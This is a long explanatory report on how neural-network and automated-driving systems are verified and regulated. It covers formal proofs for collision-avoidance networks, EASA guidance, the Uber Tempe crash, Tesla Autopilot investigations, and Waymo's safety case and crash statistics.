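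Systems that use cameras need a similar substitute for the camera. For one that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers attached a second network that generates the camera image from four numbers, including the aircraft's position and heading. Nine programs then answered all 60 questions. The answers cover every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but those images may not include a wet taxiway at dusk.

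A proof also takes the sensor readings as given, so a network can satisfy every property and still respond to a false reading, as the 737 MAX's MCAS did. Engineers have to deal with bad sensors in the usual ways, by fitting more than one and comparing their readings. Proofs also usually assume exact numbers, while an aircraft's computer rounds them. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a limit can appear or disappear depending on how a computer runs the network. Engineers can deal with this by proving a slightly stricter property than they need, such as y ≤ 1.4 instead of y ≤ 1.5.

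### What regulators ask for

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European regulator EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much the human does. The right-hand column below shows how each level applies to a collision avoidance network.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Engineers study the network's output after the flight |
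| 1 | AI assists a person | The network suggests a turn, and a remote pilot flies it |
| 2 | AI decides or acts under human oversight | The drone turns by itself while a remote pilot watches and can override it |
| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The drone turns with nobody watching |

The same 45 networks could be used at any of these levels, and their proofs would be equally valid at each, but the evidence needed about people would change. EASA asks whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and it recognises that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. At level 2, a remote pilot may have only seconds to notice a wrong turn. A strong turn in the wrong direction changes the drone's heading by 30 degrees in ten seconds.

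EASA also wants evidence about the system's purpose and limits, the selection and labelling of its data, its performance on unusual cases, and how its operator will detect problems after it enters service. Proofs like those of Katz and colleagues would supply part of the evidence on performance. EASA's paper doesn't require them, although EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on such methods in 2023.

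EASA thinks that if an organisation uses an AI-based tool's output in safety work without checking it independently, the tool should have to qualify to a standard that matches the risk. This could matter a great deal to anyone who relies on proofs, because the same reasoning applies to programs that verify neural networks, and many of those programs made mistakes in the contest.

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association ECA has a more basic objection, that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. The ACAS Xu networks are black boxes in the sense that nobody can interpret their weights. Proofs partly answer the objection because they establish how a network behaves across a whole region of inputs, even if nobody understands its inner workings. They are much less useful to an accident investigator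 who wants to know why the network gave a bad advisory in a situation that no property covered.

### Where the rules stand

EASA's detailed guidance is in what it calls a concept paper. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2. EASA published a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would fit this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation during 2026. In September 2026 the agency was still moving towards such requirements, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

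The industry's own standard is late. Since 2019 a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working on guidelines, named ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In mid-2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish them by the end of that year. By August, when the draft went out for comment, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) had moved the target to June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Companion reports, including one on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

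The American paper *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) similarly describes collision avoidance as a promising use of machine learning but reports uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.

There is no public sign that EASA or the FAA has approved a neural network for collision avoidance. EASA's September paper lists guidance, research and a draft rule among its recent work on AI, but no approved product. Proofs for all 45 networks would be strong evidence about a company's software, but there is not yet a finished standard under which the company could submit them.

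## Cars that a human driver must supervise

Millions of cars on public roads already use learned components to steer and brake, while aviation regulators are still working out how to approve a neural network that steers an aircraft away from danger. The carmakers rely on the driver to catch the software's mistakes. These are level 2 systems on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which means that they control steering and speed but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Companies testing driverless cars have used the same arrangement, with a paid employee in the driver's seat.

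### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
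|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

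The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the pedestrian, and at that speed it could stop in just over two seconds. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no record of movement. It was designed to predict that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

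Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but did not program its software to expect them. The company had identified the hazard but left it out of the software's specification. A test in which the software's label for a moving object changed would also have exposed the tracking flaw. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but repeated driving is a poor substitute for deliberately testing a known hazard.

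### A second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator during that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

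A rough calculation shows what this rule gave up. The car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². If the brakes had reached that level at once, the speed at impact would have been

v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

or about 18 mph, when in fact the car hit her at 39 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so reaching the cap would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had left. The company later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts the delay to about a third of a second, and removed the one-second wait.

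False alarms are dangerous because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The missing step was a risk assessment to compare that danger with the danger of missed emergencies, and to determine whether a person could do the task the software had been set not to do.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors. However, a British test centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly. Uber had removed an independent safeguard without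 replacing everything it did. Change control is meant to catch such modifications. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

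The US National Transportation Safety Board named the safety operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

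She broke a clear rule, but Uber had reason to expect that somebody would. In the ten months or so before the crash, it caught 18 operators using phones. It recorded operators on video but seldom reviewed the footage, usually only after someone had reported a problem. About five months before the crash, it also went from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to log unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, often enough to come to expect an uneventful trip.

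Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Nobody was responsible for noticing that the software relied on the operator, that the car's factory-installed automatic braking was off and that the second operator had been removed. Any one of these decisions might have been tolerable if the other safeguards had stayed in place. Arizona did not ask companies for a safety case, or even an application, before they tested cars with someone inside.

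### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla gives its customers a job similar to that of Uber's operator, who was a trained employee. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles turns and traffic lights. The driver must supervise both systems.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

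| What investigators found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla's front hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| An early version of FSD was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not fully on or not relevant, or cause unclear | 377 | 15 |

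The total of 956 is therefore a poor measure of how many crashes Autopilot caused. The frontal crashes are the most informative. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19. In a group of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

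These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention. The requirements evidently did not measure what mattered.

Crash records cannot show how often drivers catch Autopilot's mistakes, because a mistake caught in time causes no crash. The table could look the same even if drivers caught 999 of every 1,000 mistakes. Besides counting crashes, NHTSA compared Tesla's design with those of other carmakers and called Tesla an outlier, with weak checks on the driver and few limits on where Autopilot would work. Tesla's design also discouraged people from taking part in the driving. Autopilot resisted the driver's attempts to steer and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver make a correction and then resumed.

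Tesla's Autopilot also made it easy for drivers to misjudge whether the car was steering. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA examined 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of Autosteer switching off.

### The recall and the inquiry into the recall

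In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, accepting that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes its five parts:

- an optional setting in which accidental steering switches off the cruise control as well, so that the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
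- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- on two models, larger warnings placed higher on the screen

By January 2026 about 99 percent of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is harder to establish whether the update worked. NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry in April 2024, after 20 crashes in updated cars. All three main crash types had recurred. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the regulator could find no difference in when the warnings began. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also reports that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In the tests, a driver could change the setting while driving.

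Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the update failed, since there might have been more without it. Judging its effect requires comparing crashes per mile before and after. NHTSA asked Tesla for the necessary data, including weekly mileage with Autopilot on, split between cars with and without the update. Tesla had separately released updates aimed at crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and these could also have affected the crash rate.

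### Full Self-Driving under investigation

The largest inquiry into Tesla's FSD concerns its use in fog, sun glare and similar conditions. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a required step before seeking a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then the agency had reports of nine incidents, one of them fatal, and was examining six more.

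Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 in favour of cameras alone, and added software to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether this software warns drivers early enough for them to respond. The software serves the same purpose as the domain detector in the National Academies' plan and has the same weakness. In several crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA was still requesting information in July 2026.

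Another inquiry, from October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and traffic offences such as running red lights. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

Fatal crashes have continued. In June 2026 a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports nearly 50 special investigations into such Tesla crashes since 2016. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a death in New Jersey, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more cases. In federal crash records, "engaged" does not mean that the software caused the crash, and redactions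 in the published records make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it did.

Courts have started to divide responsibility between drivers and manufacturers. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed a 22-year-old woman. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the trial judge let the verdict stand in February 2026. In a separate case, a California judge found in late 2025 that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misled buyers. NHTSA had similarly criticized the name, which suggests that the driver is not in control.

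### How people behave behind the wheel

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has studied how people use these systems in ordinary driving. In one study, 14 people who were new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with it on and set off 3,858 attention warnings. Most responded within seconds, often by nudging the wheel. As they learned how the warnings worked, they spent more time looking away or doing other things around the time of each warning. In another study, 29 people drove a Volvo with a similar system for four weeks and were more likely to do other things while it was on.

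The samples are small, and drivers may choose to switch the system on when the road is easy and a glance at the phone seems safe. But the Tesla result is hard to dismiss, because it shows drivers learning to satisfy the monitor, which is a different skill from watching the road.

In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems, looking at how well they monitor the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly their warnings escalate and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including Autopilot and FSD. The ratings are based on design features, so they do not show that cars with better scores crash less.

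There is also no good evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS and an affiliated institute compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found no convincing benefit beyond that of simpler features such as automatic emergency braking.

### Tesla's crash rates

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it, so the reported crash rate was more than six times as high without Autopilot.

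The main problem is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that any car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, and that automation makes no difference at all. If 90 percent of automated miles and 30 percent of manual miles are on highways, then:

automated: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65

manual: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55

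The automated miles look more than twice as safe only because of where people drove them. Road type may not explain all of Tesla's ratio, but nobody can tell how much remains unexplained without crash rates for the same roads, in similar weather, with similar drivers.

Comparisons with the national average can also mislead because they count different kinds of crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve airbag deployment. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look about five and a half times safer even if they crashed equally often. Tesla can also miss severe crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

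### Better monitoring or a different task

Better driver monitoring would probably prevent some deaths, most obviously in crashes like the 59 in which the hazard was visible for five seconds or more. A camera system that detects a driver looking at a phone and sounds an alarm within a few seconds could have helped in many of these crashes, and in Tempe.

Monitoring the driver's attention would help less in the other crashes. In 50 of the 109 frontal crashes, the hazard was visible for under five seconds, and in eight of those for under two. On slippery roads, the cars usually left their lane almost as soon as they lost control, so even a driver who was watching the road had little chance to correct them. The remedy for those crashes is to keep the system from operating in conditions it cannot handle. A camera can check where a driver is looking, but it has more trouble detecting whether the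 driver is thinking about the road.

Uber's changes after the Tempe crash suggest that a driver supervising an automated car may need more support than any carmaker can give a commuter. Uber went back to putting two trained people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that chimed when the driver looked away and sent a report to a supervisor. It also cut the top speed to 25 mph and confined the cars to a one-mile loop.

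A more promising approach is to have the driver keep steering while the software assists, as in the rival systems that tolerate corrections, and to let emergency braking work in the background without supervision. Drivers would give up some convenience, which is what many of them are paying for. Some would also argue that an imperfect supervisor with good software is still safer than a tired person driving alone. That may be true of the best current systems, but it has to be judged by crash rates on comparable roads, and the published figures do not support it yet.

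Until they do, it makes sense to require strong driver monitoring but give it little weight in a safety case. If a system regularly needs the driver to take over within a few seconds, its maker should assume that some drivers will be looking elsewhere and design the car to protect people anyway.

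## Driverless taxis: safety cases and crash records

Nobody sits in the driver's seat of a driverless taxi, so its maker cannot rely on a person to brake in time. These cars are at level 4 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, meaning they do all the driving, but only within a stated operational domain. The main American operator, Waymo, started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It has described its safety methods in some detail and voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive without a driver, so outsiders can compare its engineering process with its cars' crash record.

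### A standard without a pass mark

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, written by the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories and the company Edge Case Research. It calls for a safety case and gives long lists of things the case should consider. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a draft of the standard required any developer claiming that a car's perception is adequate to report at least how often the car misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there.

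UL 4600 does not say how low those rates must be. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes that it has no pass/fail criteria for safety. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the developer even decides what "safe" means and then has to argue that the product meets that definition. The standard does strongly recommend adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. The total matters because a thousand hazards that each cause one death per billion hours together cause one death per million hours.

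This freedom is defensible while nobody knows which tests best predict safety. It also lets two companies follow the standard and put cars with very different risks on the road. Much depends on who reads the safety case and whether that reader can reject it. In 2021 Waymo proposed to the US Department of Transportation that, as a first step, developers should certify their own safety cases.

### One branch of Waymo's safety case

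The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk", the car industry's usual definition of safety. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards into three groups: those from the car's architecture, such as a blind spot between sensors; those from its driving, such as passing too close to people; and those from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

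Under this goal are twelve criteria for releasing new software, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list. They include cybersecurity, predicted crash rates, obedience to traffic rules and how often cars get stuck. The branch on avoiding collisions goes like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The service poses no unreasonable risk |
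| Hazard | The car's driving behaviour |
| Criterion | When another road user causes a conflict, the car does about as well as a model driver or better |
| Claim about the criterion | This is a reasonable thing to require |
| Claim about the evidence | The tests credibly show that the car meets it |
| Evidence | Scores from groups of test scenarios |
| Recorded limits | Covers only conflicts that others start and a fully working system; weaker for the most severe crashes |

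The model driver simulates a person who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. If, for example, another car runs a red light and Waymo's software avoids it but the model driver would have hit it, the software gets a positive score for that scenario. If both avoid it, the score is neutral. Waymo adds up the scores within each group of scenarios, and each group has its own minimum total. This comparison is stricter than one with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone. But a group can have a good total despite a bad result in a single scenario, so Waymo uses other methods to examine individual events.

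A known weakness of safety cases, which Leveson has pointed out, is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Waymo's template therefore has separate columns for limitations and rejected alternatives. The people who write the case are also not the ones who developed the testing methods, but both groups and the final reviewer work for Waymo.

The branch ends at the word "evidence" and doesn't include the evidence itself. Favarò and colleagues call the 2023 document a methods paper, and the 2025 one omits numerical targets on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo has published some test results and explained some of its targets elsewhere, but outsiders still can't check every score against its target and judge whether Waymo was right to release the software.

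### Who can still intervene

Waymo staff can remotely give a car information and directions, such as a way around a blocked street, but the car still does all the steering and braking. Waymo says it does not drive its cars by remote control.

A person needs time to control a system, and remote advisers have enough only when the car has slowed or stopped and the problem can wait. They cannot save a pedestrian who steps into the road, and the design doesn't rely on them to, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe relied on its operator to do so. Remote advice also adds a hazard, because an adviser can be wrong, and Waymo includes remote advice among the operations its safety case must cover.

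People have more control over slower decisions. A Safety Board at Waymo approves each release and decides how it goes into service. It can leave difficult conditions such as dense fog out of the domain, release the software to part of the fleet first, and limit the mileage in each city. The mileage limit works through simple arithmetic:

expected crashes = crash rate × miles driven

If Waymo were confident only that new software has fewer than one serious crash per million miles, limiting it to 100,000 miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes below 0.1. The company could then watch how the software performs before raising the limit. A separate team monitors cars on the road and can suspend all or part of the service. Waymo says single events have blocked releases and restricted services.

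NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and it oversees recalls. States can withdraw a company's permission to operate driverless cars, as California did with Cruise in 2023.

### Waymo's count of its crashes

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

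The number for human drivers takes some building. Waymo starts with police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Crash rates differ between a city centre and a quiet suburb, so it then weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. If qₐ is the share of Waymo's miles in area a and rₐ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

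Σₐ qₐ × rₐ

Finally, it adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which a NHTSA study puts at 32 percent of the total. Dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate by almost half. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo also compares crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. Its rate for these is again 82 percent lower, with no correction for unreported crashes.

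The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark also includes all drivers, even drunk drivers and people in old cars, because no public data give the mileage of sober drivers or of human taxi drivers. The result is good evidence about what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but it doesn't show that they drive better than a careful person in a new car.

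### The Insurance Institute's count

IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study started with 1,692 federal crash records for all companies' level 4 vehicles. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded incidents that were not on public roads, were not really crashes or happened while a person was driving, as well as two with no usable description. That left 736 incidents, 372 of which involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

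Most of these crashes were minor. Companies had to report almost any contact, while people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. So the three researchers read every description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of them had to agree on an answer, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" for 25 of Waymo's driverless crashes and "maybe" for 39, and counted all 64.

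Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

The result depends heavily on this sorting. If the researchers had counted all 372 incidents, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4, much worse than that of human drivers, but this would have unfairly compared every scrape by a Waymo with only the human crashes that reached the police. Counting only the clear cases would have given a rate of 0.5, so including the "maybe" cases raises Waymo's rate. The mix of cities makes little difference. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives 3.84 instead of 4.06, and Waymo's rate is still 67 percent lower.

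The study is independent in how it judged the crashes, but it relies on Waymo for the mileage and on companies' own descriptions of what happened. Its results by city also differ from Waymo's:

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles (IIHS) | Human crashes per million miles (IIHS) | Difference (IIHS, reportable crashes) | Difference (Waymo, injury crashes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −71% |
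| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −84% |

The Austin result is the easiest to explain, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. It had two crashes, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. A car with a third of the human crash rate would still have two or more crashes over that distance about one time in seven. Waymo's newer figure for Austin is based on 21 million miles.

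In San Francisco, part of the gap comes from comparing all reportable crashes with injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a difference of about 76 percent. Most of the rest comes from the benchmarks for human drivers. IIHS puts the human rate of injury crashes there at about 1.3 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.7. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its taxis operate.

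Waymo's approach is fairer in principle to taxis that drive mostly downtown, but it relies on a model of how risk varies from street to street. A harsher comparison that avoids this model uses the human injury rate that IIHS found across all four cities, about 1.5 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still less than half of that. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would erase the difference.

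Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice in 50 million miles. They had three reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, but three is too few to draw a conclusion from. About half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because there is nobody inside to hurt. This is a real benefit, although extra traffic from empty taxis could cancel it out.

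### What the record can say about deaths

The federal reports that IIHS used contain no fatal crashes of level 4 vehicles. Human drivers in the study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes, and the chance of seeing none would have been

e^(−1.1) ≈ 33%

A clean record over that distance is therefore what a third of fleets with exactly the human fatality rate would have.

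The record to June 2026 is more informative because it covers 271 million miles, over which the same human rate would have produced about six fatal crashes. Waymo's published summary does not list deaths separately, but it reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes. Those two figures imply about three such crashes, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal, and perhaps none was.

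If all three were fatal, chance would be a plausible explanation, since a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. If none was fatal, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report. The evidence on serious injuries is now strong, and it would be surprising if the fleet's death rate were higher than that of human drivers, but the summary figures do not prove that it is lower.

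### Closed lanes and police signals

The failures of 2026 barely show up in these statistics. In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after its taxis had entered closed work zones 13 times. The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The day after three taxis drove into an active construction zone, another tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

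California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. Two recalls were reported on 30 November, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned the closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to by hand. Waymo had already addressed the hand-signal problem in software. It had no fix for the closed-lane problem, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

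Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. Nobody can compare its cars with human drivers on this measure, because there is no count of how often people drive into closed lanes and no separate public figure for Waymo's freeway miles. But a car at freeway speed among people on foot could kill several of them, and the same fault had recurred after a recall, so California had reason to conclude that this was unacceptable without waiting for a death.

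These failures also fall outside the favourable crash statistics. Both human benchmarks exclude freeways, and Waymo's cars did not use freeways without a driver during the years IIHS studied. Citing the 82 percent figure to defend freeway driving would mean using evidence from one operational domain to justify operation in another.

### Cruise and the danger of pulling over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival until October 2023. In San Francisco that month, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

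An automated car is supposed to pull over for safety when something goes wrong, but here pulling over probably made her injuries worse. At Moerdijk, too, an automatic device worked as designed and helped cause the reactor explosion. A fallback needs its own hazard analysis, including the conditions that must be met before the car moves again.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company took its cars off the road, and in 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million in a settlement with NHTSA over the incomplete reports. Every outside check on a driverless taxi service starts from what the company reports, so an omission like this disables all of them. Cruise's crash rate can't show how safe its cars were in general, because IIHS had no mileage figures for the company.

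### Where an operational domain ends

Engineers can define much of a domain such as "surface streets in Phoenix, in no more than moderate rain" by mapping the streets and measuring the rain. Work zones within it are harder to specify because they may appear overnight, and road crews mark them with cones, signs, parked trucks and people waving. A police officer can also close a lane with a hand signal. In both cases, the car may no longer be allowed on a road that is unchanged on the map.

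Part of the domain's boundary is therefore marked only by signals meant for human drivers, and the car has to recognise them with the same learned perception it uses for everything else. The domain detectors in the National Academies' plan have the same weakness, because a car that misreads the cones does not detect that it has left its domain.

Waymo's release criteria cover obeying police officers in principle, because one criterion has engineers turn traffic rules into testable requirements, and obeying an officer is a traffic rule. Where its cars have failed to obey officers, either the tests lacked the right scenarios, the cars met a target that allowed too many failures, or they behaved differently on the road than in testing. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and outsiders can't tell which is right without Waymo's targets and test scores.

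Withdrawing from freeways was a sensible response, and much easier for a taxi company than for a carmaker whose customers own the cars. It removes the most dangerous version of the problem. But city streets also have work zones and police officers, so the cars still need to be able to interpret both.

### A safe product or a proven process

Waymo argues that its crash record builds confidence in its process for approving software, and that the process should give similar results as the company expands. This is a bigger claim than saying that its cars crash less often.

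There is some evidence that Waymo's review process works. IIHS researchers found in 2017 that Google's cars had a crash rate 64 percent below that of human drivers, and Waymo's own researchers found a rate 55 percent below in 2024. Waymo has replaced its software many times and moved into new cities, and the rate has stayed low. If the early results had been luck with one version, the rate would probably have risen with a later one. Something at Waymo keeps bad releases off the road or catches them early, and the review process is an obvious candidate.

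The crash record has other possible explanations. The software is not impaired by alcohol or fatigue, and the cars have expensive sensors. A company with the same car and a much less careful review might also have had a better record than the average driver. Researchers would need several companies with different processes and known mileage to separate these explanations. The other operators in the IIHS data do not publish their mileage, and IIHS wants NHTSA to require them to.

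The freeway episode counts against the stronger claim. Favarò and colleagues gave expansion to freeways as an example of a change that calls for extra readiness reviews. Waymo still expanded onto freeways, where its cars kept entering closed lanes even after a recall in June. Monitoring did pick up the incidents and nobody was hurt, so this one failure doesn't show that the process is worthless. But it does mean that a regulator shouldn't accept a good record on city streets, plus the same process, as enough to approve driving on a new kind of road.

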